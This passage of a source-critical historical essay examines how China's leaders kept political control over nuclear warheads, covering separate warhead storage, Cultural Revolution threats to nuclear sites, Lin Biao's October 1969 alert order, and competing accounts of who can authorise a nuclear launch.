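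Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, and the legal reason for it looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to hand over nuclear weapons or to help non-nuclear countries get them. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, and a lock is meant to prevent an explosion. However, neither Agnew nor Hecker is a neutral witness on whether Washington made a mistake. Agnew told the story in an interview many years later, and Hecker took part in such exchanges himself and favours cooperation between the laboratories.

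Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, quoted a news report that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing the technology with China because some officials feared that it would reveal too much about American weapons. According to Hecker, Yang Fujia brought five visitors connected with China's weapons programme to Los Alamos in February 1994, including Qian Shaojun, a general from the defence science establishment. Hecker went to China in March and presented a paper on cooperation to the Department of Energy in June. By then Los Alamos had received Chinese approaches about nuclear weapon safety and security, and proposals for joint scientific research and non-proliferation work.

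These requests are good evidence that Chinese weapon scientists wanted to know about locks, but weaker evidence that the leadership was anxious about control, because asking for a lock is also a way to learn how American warheads work. The Chinese also asked Agnew many questions about Los Alamos and the American programme. The Americans were collecting information too. Agnew took rock samples from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse, and three of the five visitors to the site in June 1990 worked in or with American intelligence.

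Cunningham concludes that China probably has technical use-controls, and that it developed them itself, had Russian help, or both. Hecker saw several signs of close cooperation between Russian and Chinese weapon institutes in the 1990s, and a senior Chinese weapon scientist told him in 1994 that the institutes were working together on a type of fusion research. This makes Russian help more plausible but does not show that the two sides discussed use-controls.

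If Chinese weapon scientists were asking Agnew for locks in 1982, China probably had no satisfactory ones. Its warheads had just come under the same command as its missiles, and the missile force would soon be able to launch on its own. Separate storage therefore protected against unauthorised use in a way that nothing else could. Cunningham argues that the practice shows a preference for control because locks had made it unnecessary, but this applies only from the 1990s at the earliest. In the early 1980s, even leaders who cared only moderately about unauthorised use would have kept the warheads apart.

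### Design or necessity

The original split owed much to circumstance. The weapons programme had no missile force to supply, so it stored its first warheads next to the factory. Leaving them there in 1966 was a decision, even if nobody discussed it, but a cautious government with an inexperienced missile force would have done the same. The strongest sign of deliberate design comes after 1979, when the Second Artillery owned the store and could have issued warheads to its brigades, as it did other equipment, but Base 22 kept holding them separately. Even this had a practical explanation while China lacked good locks and its missiles were slow to prepare.

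The people in charge changed much less than the organisation did. Jia surveyed the storage sites in 1958, headed the committee that imposed order around Factory 221 in 1967, and was moving the store by 1969. Yao Shumei was Base 22's political commissar from its early years until the Second Artillery took over in 1979. Few senior officials in China kept their positions throughout the Cultural Revolution. This continuity fits the personal explanation, that leaders entrust the warheads to particular people and leave them in place. But technical specialists often stay in post because nobody else can do their work, and the published accounts do not show how well Mao or Nie knew either man.

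Mark Stokes, an American analyst, gives more weight to politics. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), he attributes the separate system to the warheads' "political significance and potential consequences of an accident, incident, or unauthorized use". This explanation combines several motives that would favour different arrangements. Leaders who feared accidents would want the best engineers to keep the warheads, wherever they worked, while leaders who feared a faction would want custodians with no ties to any military commander, even if they were worse engineers. Base 22, under the defence science commission, offered both expertise and independence from commanders, which is one reason the motive is hard to infer from the arrangement.

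China's leaders seem to have worried more about somebody using a nuclear weapon, by mistake or for his own ends, than about somebody stealing the materials to make one. They put their effort into controlling finished warheads, while Hecker judges that in 1994 the protection and accounting of nuclear materials was inadequate in both the civil and the military parts of the programme. Leaders who feared theft above all would have kept careful records of plutonium and enriched uranium.

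Better documents would narrow the question considerably. The orders Mao gave the Shangqiu school in 1958, and the survey's report, would show whether the planners chose remote sites to protect warheads from foreign attack, accidents or other Chinese. Records of the 1966 decision to found the Second Artillery would show whether anyone proposed giving it Base 22 and why the leadership declined. An objection that the missile force lacked trained engineers would support the strategic explanation, and a warning about its commanders' loyalty would support the political one. The full text of the 1967 regulations should show who could order a warhead out of storage, which published summaries leave out. The order that transferred Base 22 at the end of the 1970s is probably the most valuable document, because it would have had to specify what the Second Artillery's commander could do with the warheads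 and what still needed the CMC's approval.

Chinese archives are unlikely to release any of this soon, but sources outside China may help. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos weapon scientist and intelligence analyst, visited Lop Nur in 1990. Coll (2001) reported in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* that Stillman had made nine trips to China by 1999, visited nearly all its secret nuclear weapons facilities and recorded detailed histories of the programme from its leading scientists. When Coll wrote, the US government was blocking publication of Stillman's memoir.

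## Whether control held during the Cultural Revolution

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966, accusing senior officials of abandoning socialism and calling on young people to attack them. The failure of his economic campaign, the Great Leap Forward, had weakened him, and he used the new movement to silence critics and recover his power. Students formed Red Guard groups and workers formed rebel groups, and these were soon fighting one another as well as the officials. Mao's most prominent targets were Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping. In early 1967 the leadership extended the movement to the army. By 1968 three groups were competing under Mao, centred on his wife, Jiang Qing; the defence minister, Lin Biao; and the premier, Zhou Enlai. Zhou's group was more moderate and included Marshal Nie Rongzhen, the head of the nuclear programme. The formal phase of the movement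 ended in 1969, the year Lin became Mao's chosen successor. Purges continued until Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia in September 1971, and the country remained unstable until Mao's death in 1976.

In turmoil like the Cultural Revolution, a government can lose control of its nuclear weapons in four ways: someone seizes a warhead; someone takes over a site where warheads are made, tested or stored; the chain of command breaks down, so that orders do not arrive or units do not obey them; or units obey an order from someone who had no right to give it. In January 1990, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons near Baku. In August 1991, the leaders of a failed Soviet coup held the portable consoles used to order a nuclear launch. No comparable event is known to have happened in China, but the published evidence does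 show that factions disrupted the main nuclear weapons plant, army units took sides in the fighting, and there was a national alert in October 1969 that Mao may not have approved.

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, claimed that China "nearly lost control of its nuclear arsenal" in these years when it introduced a 2013 study by Mark Stokes, the analyst who links the separate storage of warheads to their political significance. Stokes, who works from limited historical data, is more careful. He describes a period in which instability could have led to the loss of China's small stockpile, but he doesn't claim that anyone took a warhead. At least one journalist has relied on his study for a much more dramatic story, so the study's mistakes matter.

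### The missile test of October 1966

China fired a DF-2 missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory on 27 October 1966, about five months after the Cultural Revolution began. According to Stokes, the newly founded Second Artillery carried out the test under the influence of radicals who wanted to speed up the nuclear programme, and some people thought it looked unauthorised. In November 2014 an investigative journalist wrote that Red Guards had launched the missile. If this were true, it would be by far the worst loss of control in this period, because rebels would have fired a nuclear weapon over Chinese towns without the leadership's consent.

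Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, showed that the story of radicals influencing the test was wrong. Kulacki, who then managed East Asian work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, traced the test to a CMC meeting in Beijing's Western Hills in early 1966, where the institutions that built the missile and the warhead reported on whether a combined test could succeed. On 11 March, two months before the Cultural Revolution began, Zhou chaired the meeting that decided to go ahead. Mao and Zhou authorised the test, Nie supervised it, and Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had returned from the United States, certified that it was technically feasible. Stokes's only source for the radicals' influence was a 1985 magazine excerpt from Nie's memoirs, but Nie describes a careful process that ended with Mao and Zhou's approval.

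Kulacki relies on histories published in China, and he accepts that they are not objective. The archives behind them are closed even to trusted researchers in China's weapons laboratories. A government that wanted to look orderly would prefer this version of the test. But the same histories also include Zhou's unflattering remark to the March meeting that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. Kulacki's account is also more plausible on practical grounds, because the Second Artillery could hardly have organised such a test by itself. It was less than four months old, could barely operate its missiles and did not hold the warheads.

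The histories do record a different scare, over the warhead's journey to the test. Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China that autumn, and the officials in charge feared they would take the one scheduled to carry warheads out of Qinghai. The leaders of the warhead storage facility telephoned Zhou and begged him to prevent this. According to Kulacki, the officials were worried about delay, because losing the train could have postponed the test indefinitely. Students in control of a train carrying nuclear warheads would have been dangerous whatever their intentions. The officials' fear that the train would be taken is the closest thing to the loss of a weapon in the published record.

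Nie also asked Zhou for an order to keep the political movement out of the nuclear complex by banning wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions", the meetings at which a crowd denounced and humiliated its victim. He was thinking of the coming hydrogen bomb test as well as the missile. Meanwhile, radicals in the laboratories were challenging his leadership of the programme. Stokes thought the radicals wanted to speed up weapons development, but Kulacki's evidence suggests the leadership mainly feared they would slow it down.

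Zhou's orders protected the programme as no regulation did, because officials in Qinghai could reach him and he still had Mao's confidence. Political control in these months depended on a few senior men who could be reached by telephone. This gives some support to the personal explanation, in which control depends on who holds which post, since an official with less standing than Zhou could not have kept the Red Guards out.

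### The students and the general, early 1967

In January 1967, Stokes writes, a radical group from an important military institute in the north-eastern city of Harbin tried to occupy nuclear facilities by force. Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, led the group. Nie ordered it intercepted, and the takeover failed.

The guards who carried out Nie's orders had to decide that he was acting with Mao's authority and that Mao's nephew was not, even though Mao had called on young radicals like his nephew to attack officials. They seem to have judged correctly, but the official rules gave them little help, because both sides claimed to be carrying out Mao's wishes.

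The second threat came a month later from Wang Enmao, the commander of the Xinjiang Military Region, who said he would take the Lop Nur test base by force unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. 记忆 (2011), a Chinese journal on the Cultural Revolution whose name means "Remembrance", lists three connected but independent centres of power in Xinjiang: the regional government, the military region, and the Production and Construction Corps, a large organisation of soldier-settlers. The test base belonged to none of them. It answered to the defence science commission in Beijing, so Wang was threatening to seize a site outside his command.

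Stokes gives no specific reference for the threat. For more on these months he refers the reader to *China Builds the Bomb*, the 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, so the two books should probably not count as independent sources. The claim fits the circumstances, since Wang had troops close to the base, a grievance against the Red Guards and few other ways to put pressure on Beijing. But the short published version is consistent with Wang either holding the test site hostage or offering to protect it from students. His message and the reply to it would settle the point.

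If Wang had carried out the threat, he would have gained a test range but not an arsenal. Warheads came to Lop Nur from Qinghai for tests, and the hydrogen bomb test was four months away. He could have delayed the programme that Mao and Nie cared most about, but he could not have used a nuclear weapon unless one happened to be on the site. Even then, he would have needed help from the technical staff who knew how to fire it.

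In both episodes, someone outside the nuclear chain of command proposed to take over a nuclear facility but did not do so.

### Factory 221

Events at Factory 221, the weapons plant in Qinghai, were much worse and are much better documented. At its peak the plant had 18 workshops spread over 220 square miles of grassland, with up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards. Soviet advisers had helped choose the site in the 1950s, which made it politically suspect once China and the Soviet Union became enemies. In September 1966 the engineers split into rival factions, one of which supported the more radical side of the Cultural Revolution.

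In February 1967 the radicals accused the factory's leaders of betraying socialism and helped to occupy the offices of the provincial newspaper in Xining, the capital of Qinghai. On 23 February Beijing ordered the province's military commander, Liu Xianquan, to take the building back. His deputy, Zhao Yongfu, used armed troops, who killed 169 civilians and injured 178. The violence spread to other parts of the city the next day. Stokes takes these figures from a 2006 history of the Cultural Revolution by Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals, which makes them more reliable than his account of the missile test.

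On 5 March, at Nie's urging, Zhou authorised martial law in Qinghai and told the army to take over the factory. Jia Qianrui, the general who had surveyed sites for warhead storage in 1958, led the five-man committee in charge. On 17 June China exploded its first hydrogen bomb, in its sixth nuclear test in less than three years.

Beijing had lost the ability to run its main weapons plant by ordinary means and had recovered it with soldiers. This is the best-documented threat to a nuclear site in this period. It did not amount to a rebel takeover, because the radicals fought over a newspaper office, not the bomb workshops, and Stokes does not describe any faction reaching the nearby warhead store, which had its own guard and storage units. The hydrogen bomb test shows that the scientists were soon able to work again, but it is much weaker evidence of how safe the finished warheads were in the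 weeks before the army arrived.

Martial law did not protect the programme's staff. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026) reports that between 1969 and 1971 about 80 per cent of managers and about 90 per cent of senior and mid-level scientists and technicians in the nuclear research and manufacturing facilities were persecuted. The persecution killed the director, Wu Jilin, and many of the programme's most capable experts. Officials locked up others for "quarantine and investigation", accusing them of setting up secret groups for assassination and sabotage.

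Much of what outsiders know about daily life during the persecution comes from Wei Shijie, a physicist who arrived at the plant in 1964, aged 23, and spent 26 years in the weapons programme. In 2009 he began posting his story in instalments on an internet message board, as a novel whose hero is plainly himself. A university press in Beijing published it as a book in 2019. In an interview for The Independent's *Plant 221*, a report first written for the New York Times, Wei said he had watched interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the plant's leading scientists, who died a few days later. He estimated that about 4,000 people were detained and interrogated. About 50 died, by execution, beating or suicide.

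The novel's reliability is uncertain. Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, looked for evidence of one important episode, a radiation accident in a Beijing laboratory that led to the death of the hero's fiancée, and found none. He thinks that some of the characters may be embellished but that the central events match the historical record. Wei's numbers also fit Zhao's percentages. Four thousand detainees would be roughly 13 per cent of a workforce of 30,000, which is compatible with a far higher rate among the few thousand people at the top. Both describe a purge that fell hardest on the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

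The museum at the site mentions none of this, and some former officials have urged Wei not to dwell on it. Hui Zhang's 2025 technical history, which Zhao reviews alongside Wei's novel, uses open sources to reconstruct the aims and results of all 46 Chinese nuclear tests, and also follows the relations between scientists, officers and political leaders. Such histories can establish what the programme achieved, but historians still depend mainly on a small number of survivors to learn what its leaders did to its staff.

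In 1967 the army dealt with rebels who endangered the plant, but by 1969 the danger came from officials acting for the party, who treated the plant's own experts as spies and saboteurs. Officials had done something similar in 1958, when they cleared local herders from the site. Yin Shusheng, a police officer who investigated the clearance, wrote that officials who feared an uprising imprisoned about 700 herders, 17 of whom died under interrogation, and drove out up to 9,000. Political control was strict on both occasions. In 1969 it also created a risk to the weapons that the slogan about the party and the gun does not cover, because the people who knew how to build a safe warhead and notice when one was becoming unsafe were in detention.

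The Cultural Revolution is a difficult case for the explanation that puts political control first. If leaders wanted control because they feared accidents and misuse, persecuting nine in ten of the senior technical staff was a reckless way to get it. The persecution makes more sense if they feared disloyalty above all and were willing to accept a less competent programme to prevent it.

### The army splits and the missile force loses its leaders

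Commissars and party committees are supposed to hold a party army together in a political crisis by keeping its officers loyal, but this works only if the party itself is united. In early 1967 the Cultural Revolution entered the armed forces mainly through the commissars, who were doing what the party asked of them. Once the party's leaders were divided, a commissar had to decide which of them officers should be loyal to, and commissars in neighbouring units could reach different answers.

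Dong and Walder (2018), in *Forces of Disorder*, studied the fighting in the eastern city of Xuzhou between 1967 and 1969. Regional army units joined the battles between rebel groups and split into factions to a degree that surprised historians. A divided army threatens nuclear control more than a disobedient one, because each side can believe it is following orders.

Wuhan came close to open mutiny in July 1967, when the army in the city fought the Red Guards and people were killed. Mao, the chairman of the CMC, was there at the time. In the early hours of 21 July his closest advisers put him on a plane out because they feared for his safety and did not trust the troops in the city. The China Project's *The problem with Mao’s ‘continuous’ revolution* (2023) recounts that his supporters spoke of an armed counter-revolutionary rebellion. This was the winning side's description, and the soldiers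 may well have thought they were defending order against a mob.

Rebels were also getting hold of ordinary weapons, which led Beijing to issue an order in 1967 forbidding soldiers to hand over arms, ammunition, vehicles or supplies to any organisation or individual. The order required people who had already seized such things to seal and return them, and told garrisons to open fire if persuasion failed. Nuclear warheads were few and much more strictly guarded, but the order suggests that a store's military status did little to protect it that year.

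None of the known fighting in Xuzhou or Wuhan involved a missile unit. The missile force did not answer to regional commanders, so a general in Wuhan could not have ordered its units to join him, although the 1967 regulations could not stop their officers from sympathising with him. The force reported directly to the CMC, but factional struggle still reached its headquarters, and purges removed its first leaders before it was operational.

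Their removal did little harm to custody of the warheads, which Base 22 and its long-serving officers held. Stokes argues that Zhou and Nie saved the programme by isolating Base 22 from the rest of the army, including the Second Artillery. He may be giving them too much credit for this arrangement, since missiles and warheads were already separated before the crisis.

The first years of the Cultural Revolution partly support each of the three explanations. As the political-control explanation predicts, the leaders went to great lengths to shield the weapons programme, though they did not shield the missile force's commanders. The strategic explanation predicts that readiness would suffer more than custody, and it did. The missile force lost its leaders and its command system fell behind, but there is no sign that any warheads went missing. The personal explanation fits how this happened,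 with Zhou, Nie and Jia stepping in one after another to do what the institutions could not. The alert of October 1969 is the evidence for testing what the personal explanation predicts about a real split among the top leaders.

### The alert of October 1969

The crisis began on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri river, where Chinese soldiers ambushed and killed a party of Soviet border guards on 2 March 1969. The two sides fought there again on 15 March, with larger forces, and clashed elsewhere along the border in the following months. According to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA, Mao meant the ambush to deter the Soviet Union, which had built up its forces on the border and invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders saw it as aggression. They offered negotiations but also hinted several times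 that they might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities.

Beijing ignored the hints until 27 August, when CIA director Richard Helms told the press that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. The Chinese leaders apparently reasoned that the Americans would not have made this public unless they believed it. On 10 September, US Secretary of State William Rogers sent President Nixon a memorandum on the possibility of a Soviet strike. When Moscow proposed talks again, Beijing agreed.

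Agreeing to talks made the leadership more frightened. Mao and Lin began to suspect, with little reliable evidence, that the talks were a cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October the central leaders, including Mao, had left Beijing.

Lin, who was running the army's affairs at the time, then put the whole PLA on alert with an order later known as the "No. 1 Order". According to the South China Morning Post, which summarised an account in a magazine published by the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 ships to scatter from their bases and had important archives moved from Beijing to the south-west. The figures come from an official publication and are plausible for a nationwide order. The same account says that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would launch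 missiles at 130 Soviet cities if Moscow attacked China. That would have been an extraordinary threat to make on behalf of a country with which Washington had no diplomatic relations, and the claim would need support from American or Soviet records to be credible.

Cunningham dates Lin's order to 17 October, while CNA and Stokes date it to 18 October, perhaps because it took a night to reach the units.

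It is harder to establish whether the order covered nuclear missiles. Lewis and Xue claim in *Imagined Enemies* (2006) that it explicitly included the missile force. CNA also says that China put its rudimentary nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Cunningham treats the episode as the only known incident involving China's nuclear command system, but warns that there is very little reliable information about the missile force's role.

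Wu objects that the missiles would have been of little use for threatening retaliation, because the force was weak and the DF-2 did not have the range to hit a Soviet city. This is a good reason to doubt that the missile force mattered much in October 1969, but it does not show that Lin left it out of the alert. Chinese military texts give a different reason for alerting missile units when an attack seems near, which is to help them survive it. A force that feared a strike on its facilities would have wanted to move or hide its missiles even if they could not reach Moscow. Soviet troops in Mongolia were also much closer than any large Soviet city, little more than 500 kilometres from Beijing according to a 2011 Chinese history by Tao Chun and Chen Huaiguo that Kulacki translates. In any case, an order to the entire army would probably have reached the missile force unless someone exempted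 it.

Whether Lin had Mao's approval matters more, because Mao was chairman of the CMC and Lin only a vice chairman. Stokes writes that Lin acted independently, apparently without clearing the order with Mao, and that Mao was furious at what looked very much like a coup. According to Lewis and Xue, Zhou then summoned General Huang Yongsheng, the chief of the general staff, and four members of the group that ran the CMC's daily business. He demanded to know the background of the order, how far it had gone, and who had named it after the vice chairman. The name mattered because it suggested that a vice chairman could give orders to the whole army.

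There is also a strong case that Lin did not usurp Mao's authority. Mao shared the fear of a Soviet attack and had left Beijing because of it. That year the party congress had called on the country to prepare for major nuclear wars, and Mao had personally led the drafting of a directive that told the army to get ready for an early, large-scale and nuclear war, as Zhao notes. When Lin, as defence minister, dispersed the troops a few months later, he was hardly defying Mao. In *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996), Teiwes and Sun accordingly tend to play down any conflict between the two men over the order.

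Hindsight has also distorted the record. After Lin's death in 1971, the party declared him a traitor and treated everything he had done as evidence of a plot. The historian Gao Hua (2008), in *革命政治的變異和退化* (roughly, "The Mutation and Degeneration of Revolutionary Politics"), notes that Jiang Qing's radical group, the "Gang of Four", helped prepare the official documents on Lin's fall. The party largely kept the documents' conclusions after 1979, although some are doubtful, and the basic archives remain closed. Gao is equally wary of the recollections that Lin's associates and their families have published since, many of which are sympathetic to Lin. Both the witnesses who say that Mao was furious and those who say that Lin was only doing his job therefore had reasons to say so.

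Most of this evidence suggests that Mao wanted the army ready for war and that Lin overstepped by turning that wish into detailed orders, in his own name, without waiting for Mao to approve them. If so, units obeyed someone other than the leader in October 1969, though the case was mild because they were put on alert and there is no sign that anyone considered a launch. But Mao may have approved the order in advance and changed his mind, or later found it useful to say that he had not approved it. The present evidence makes this kind of failure plausible but does not prove it.

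An order from the vice chairman, who was also the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, would have looked the same to the units whether or not Mao had seen it. When this one went out, the leaders were scattered around the country, which made it harder for Moscow to kill them all at once but also harder for anyone to check an order with Mao. Soviet jamming was interrupting communications between front-line units and their superiors that same year, according to accounts that Cunningham cites, though it probably did not affect the missile force.

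Putting the missile force on alert did not by itself give the missiles their warheads. Most of the warheads were held by Base 22, which was under the defence science commission and part of Nie's programme. To arm the missiles, Lin would also have needed the base's cooperation, and Nie had good reason to distrust him. Lin and Jiang Qing had attacked Nie and the other moderate marshals at a party meeting in October 1968, a year before the alert. Cunningham does not mention any warhead leaving its depot in the month of the alert, and it is not known whether Lin asked for one.

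## Who can order a nuclear launch

The units that received Lin Biao's alert order in October 1969 could not tell whether Mao had approved it. Since then the PLA has built a command system with alert stages, a joint command centre in Beijing and a dedicated network for the missile force. Outsiders can describe in some detail how an order travels through this system, but they know much less about the decision to launch. They disagree about whether that decision is made by the Central Military Commission, the party's Politburo Standing Committee, or the commission's chairman, who usually sits on both.

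### Three accounts of the decision

According to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, only the Central Military Commission can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) considers the book unusually candid because a committee of experts wrote it to educate Chinese officers, not for a political or diplomatic purpose. But officers only need to know that a valid order comes from the commission, so the book could easily leave out an earlier meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee.

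According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2024 study of Chinese nuclear command, Lewis and Xue's *Making China's nuclear war plan* (2012) holds that the Politburo Standing Committee decides whether to use nuclear weapons, then passes the authority to the CMC. The article's distinction between nuclear policy and nuclear strategy suggests why. Political leaders set policy and announce it to the world. Strategy, which is subject to policy, covers deployments, alerts and targets, and the military rarely discusses it in public. A decision to use nuclear weapons for the first time in China's history would surely count as policy.

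Gregory Kulacki, who traced the approval of the 1966 missile test, says the chairman would make the decision and consult both bodies. For his view, the 2024 study cites MacDonald (2017), a paper by Eryn MacDonald in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, which the Union of Concerned Scientists published. On its website, the organisation more tentatively gives the authority to the commission "or perhaps its chair alone", and acknowledges that later reforms may have changed the procedure. These accounts are all one organisation's interpretation of a single Chinese military text from 2004, probably the leaked missile-force textbook whose origins Wortzel distrusted.

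Cunningham describes a stricter rule, under which the top leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise any alert and any use of nuclear weapons. Her source is a 2015 book on the party's thinking about military reform, published by the Academy of Military Sciences' publishing house. Elsewhere she writes, less exactly, that the commission and the Politburo order a higher alert. The Politburo is the larger body from which the Standing Committee is drawn, and it would take longer to assemble.

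The institute's study presents the view that Xi holds ultimate authority as one of several, but The Washington Times (2024) reported it as the institute's conclusion.

Some of the disagreement may come from writers describing different stages of one procedure. The Standing Committee could decide whether to retaliate, the chairman could give the decision and the commission could issue the order, so each account would be right about its own part. The accounts conflict only if the people involved disagree. According to *Chairman of the Central Military Commission (China)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, the chairman is usually the party's general secretary and the only member of the Standing Committee with direct responsibility for the armed forces. If the Standing Committee and the commission must both agree, the mostly civilian Standing Committee can stop a launch. If the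 commission decides alone, the chairman decides with a group made up mostly of generals. If the chairman decides alone, he can hear both groups and ignore them.

Pakistan, by comparison, requires its nuclear council to reach a consensus before a launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. No published Chinese source gives a voting rule for either Chinese body.

The chairman's claim to launch authority has probably grown stronger since these sources appeared. They rely on Chinese texts from 2004 to 2015. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chairman responsibility system*, the party wrote that system into its own constitution in October 2017, thirty-five years after it entered the state constitution. The system gives the chairman the last word on military matters, which is hard to reconcile with a commission that could outvote him on a nuclear launch. It is easier to reconcile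 with a Standing Committee that he consults when there is time, which is close to Kulacki's view. Whether he must consult it is unknown.

### Checking the constitution

The official text of the state constitution, which the state newspaper China Daily publishes in English, makes the CMC's chair responsible to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2024 study cites the constitution for the claim that the chair is responsible to the Politburo Standing Committee, which would give Lewis and Xue's account a legal basis if it were correct. The study seems to confuse the two committees because their names are similar. The Politburo Standing Committee is a small group of party leaders, while the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress is the legislature's permanent organ, whose members may not hold executive office.

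China's constitution covers war but not nuclear weapons. When the National People's Congress is not in session, its Standing Committee may declare a state of war if another country attacks China or a defence treaty requires it, and the president then announces the decision. The constitution does not require such a declaration before China fires a missile, and the leadership seems very unlikely to wait for a legislative session after a nuclear explosion on Chinese soil.

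The constitution also has no rule requiring the CMC chairman to consult anyone. Article 88 provides for executive meetings of the State Council and lists who attends them, but the two articles on the CMC do not provide for any meetings. A chairman who ordered a launch without consulting anyone would therefore break no published state law, though he might well break a party rule that outsiders have never seen.

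### From alert to launch

China's leaders would make at least two decisions before a nuclear launch, one to raise the alert level and another to fire. Cunningham describes three alert levels. In peacetime the missile force is on the first, with warheads and missiles kept separate. On the second, units prepare to carry out a launch order. On the third, they are ready to launch and wait for the order.

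The 2024 study has six levels, from a standing state of war preparedness to the formal order to fire, according to The Washington Times. The first and last levels fit fairly well with Cunningham's three tiers. Standing preparedness looks like her first tier, and the order to fire would come after her third because it is not a state of alert. The four levels in between may be finer divisions of the preparations in her second and third tiers, or they may come from a different set of regulations, perhaps for the PLA as a whole. The published summaries do not include enough detail to tell which.

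The leadership could raise the alert level before an attack to help the nuclear force survive, but under no first use it cannot order a launch until a nuclear weapon has hit China. To help confirm such a strike, the army began building a system to detect nuclear explosions in 1974, and in the 1980s it linked the reporting centres to the military regions and the CMC. The PLA's official glossary lists seismic waves, very low-frequency sound, electromagnetic pulses and radiation among the signs that such a system detects. The leaders would know from a confirmed explosion that somebody had attacked, but not necessarily who.

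After the decision, the CMC probably sends the order to its Joint Operations Command Center in Beijing. According to the 2024 study, a "Supreme Command" headed by Xi within the centre chooses the targets, while the Rocket Force generally only advises on them. The centre would then send the order to Rocket Force headquarters in the north-west of the city, which would send it to one of six missile Bases, in Liaoning, Anhui, Yunnan, Henan, Hunan or Gansu province. Each Base commands several brigades, and the order would pass from the Base to a brigade, then to a battalion and a launch company. The 1967 regulations ended the chain at the battalion, and by 2004 the force had added the company.

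Launch companies are divided into platoons. Each nuclear brigade has a communications regiment that keeps it in touch with headquarters. In 2014 the military press reported that such units were training to set up a field network, with telephone, video and command links, within 30 minutes.

Rocket Force headquarters can also send an order straight to a brigade, battalion or company. Chinese officers call this skipping echelons, and the force's automated command system makes it possible. Distant commanders can watch launch preparations on live video and speak to the people carrying out the launch. The 2004 textbook describes skipping echelons as a way to keep control of units when an attack has destroyed their Base.

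If each link in the chain had a 90 per cent chance of working after an attack, independently of the others, an order sent through all six links from the commission to a launch company would arrive about 53 per cent of the time. If headquarters contacted the company directly, the order would pass through three links and arrive about 73 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, and a real attack would probably damage several links at once.

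Skipping levels also changes who could stop a bad order. Officers at a Base, a brigade and a battalion would each see an order sent by the full route before the company did, and any of them might query it, but the short route can bypass them all. This suits leaders who worry about a disloyal Base commander, because he cannot block or secretly change a genuine order. It is less reassuring if the false order comes from the top of the missile force. Cunningham writes in general terms that top leaders can skip levels, but in her detailed description the short cut begins at Rocket Force headquarters. If the CMC cannot reach a launch company directly, the officers at headquarters are the only part of the force that every order has to pass through.

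### Nuclear and conventional command lines

Nuclear missile units take orders only from the CMC, while conventional missile units can also take them from a regional headquarters, called a theatre command. According to Army Recognition, a trade publication, the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military describes the same division, but with theatre commanders only "likely" controlling conventional operations.

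The military reason for the difference is timing. In a war over Taiwan, conventional missiles would strike airfields and ports just before aircraft and ships moved in, and the officer running the campaign would need to coordinate them. The command networks of some conventional brigades connect to the PLA's joint operations platform for this purpose. A nuclear counter-attack needs little coordination with troops on the ground. The political reason is at least as strong. A theatre commander already has ground, naval and air forces in one region, much as a warlord had a province, and nuclear missiles would make him a serious threat to the Party leadership.

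The Second Artillery had only nuclear missiles until 1993, when it formed its first conventional unit. Its conventional weapons began in 1984, when the astronautics ministry told its missile designers to develop a conventional missile mainly for sale abroad. Work on the overall design started the next year. The missile, which the army called the DF-15, had a range of 600 kilometres and could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. Lewis and Xue write that the commission wanted such missiles to compensate quickly for a weak air force and navy. Conventional and nuclear units probably shared one command and communications system at least until the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Cunningham thinks the two systems have become more separate since then, though she finds this hard to confirm with open sources.

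The nuclear and conventional chains of command have not separated completely, because every Base still commands both types of brigade. A Base commander may therefore pass on orders from the CMC to a nuclear brigade while a nearby conventional brigade works for a theatre commander. In a crisis, the Base commander and his staff would have to keep the two sets of orders separate.

The problem is more acute for missiles such as the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. The 2024 study describes brigades with both roles, and drills in which they make conventional precision strikes followed immediately by a nuclear counter-strike. If a theatre commander directs the conventional strike, the CMC has to take command of the same launchers before the nuclear one. The commission could avoid this handover by commanding these brigades from the start, but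 the theatre commander would then lose direct control of some of his most useful weapons. Published sources do not show which arrangement it prefers. Under either arrangement, controlling a launcher does not give a theatre commander a nuclear warhead for it, since only the top leadership can order warheads out of storage.

Mixed brigades do little to help a rebellious general, but they do more to weaken the leadership's control over how a nuclear war starts. An enemy that sees a missile leave a mixed brigade cannot know whether it is carrying a nuclear warhead. Lewis and Xue describe a worst case in which China fires conventional missiles first, the retaliation destroys some of its nuclear forces, and escalation to nuclear war becomes likely. The enemy might also hit nuclear units by accident while hunting for conventional ones. According to the 2024 study, China leaves open the possibility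 of answering a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, despite its no-first-use policy. The party reserves the nuclear order for its highest leaders, but a theatre commander's conventional strike could make them feel they have to give it.

Cunningham is more optimistic than Lewis and Xue because China's nuclear and conventional command systems are becoming more separate, which makes an accidental attack on the nuclear system less likely. Separate networks would not reduce the risk of an accidental attack on the nuclear missiles themselves, though, since a DF-26 launcher looks the same on either network.

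### Who would have held authority in practice

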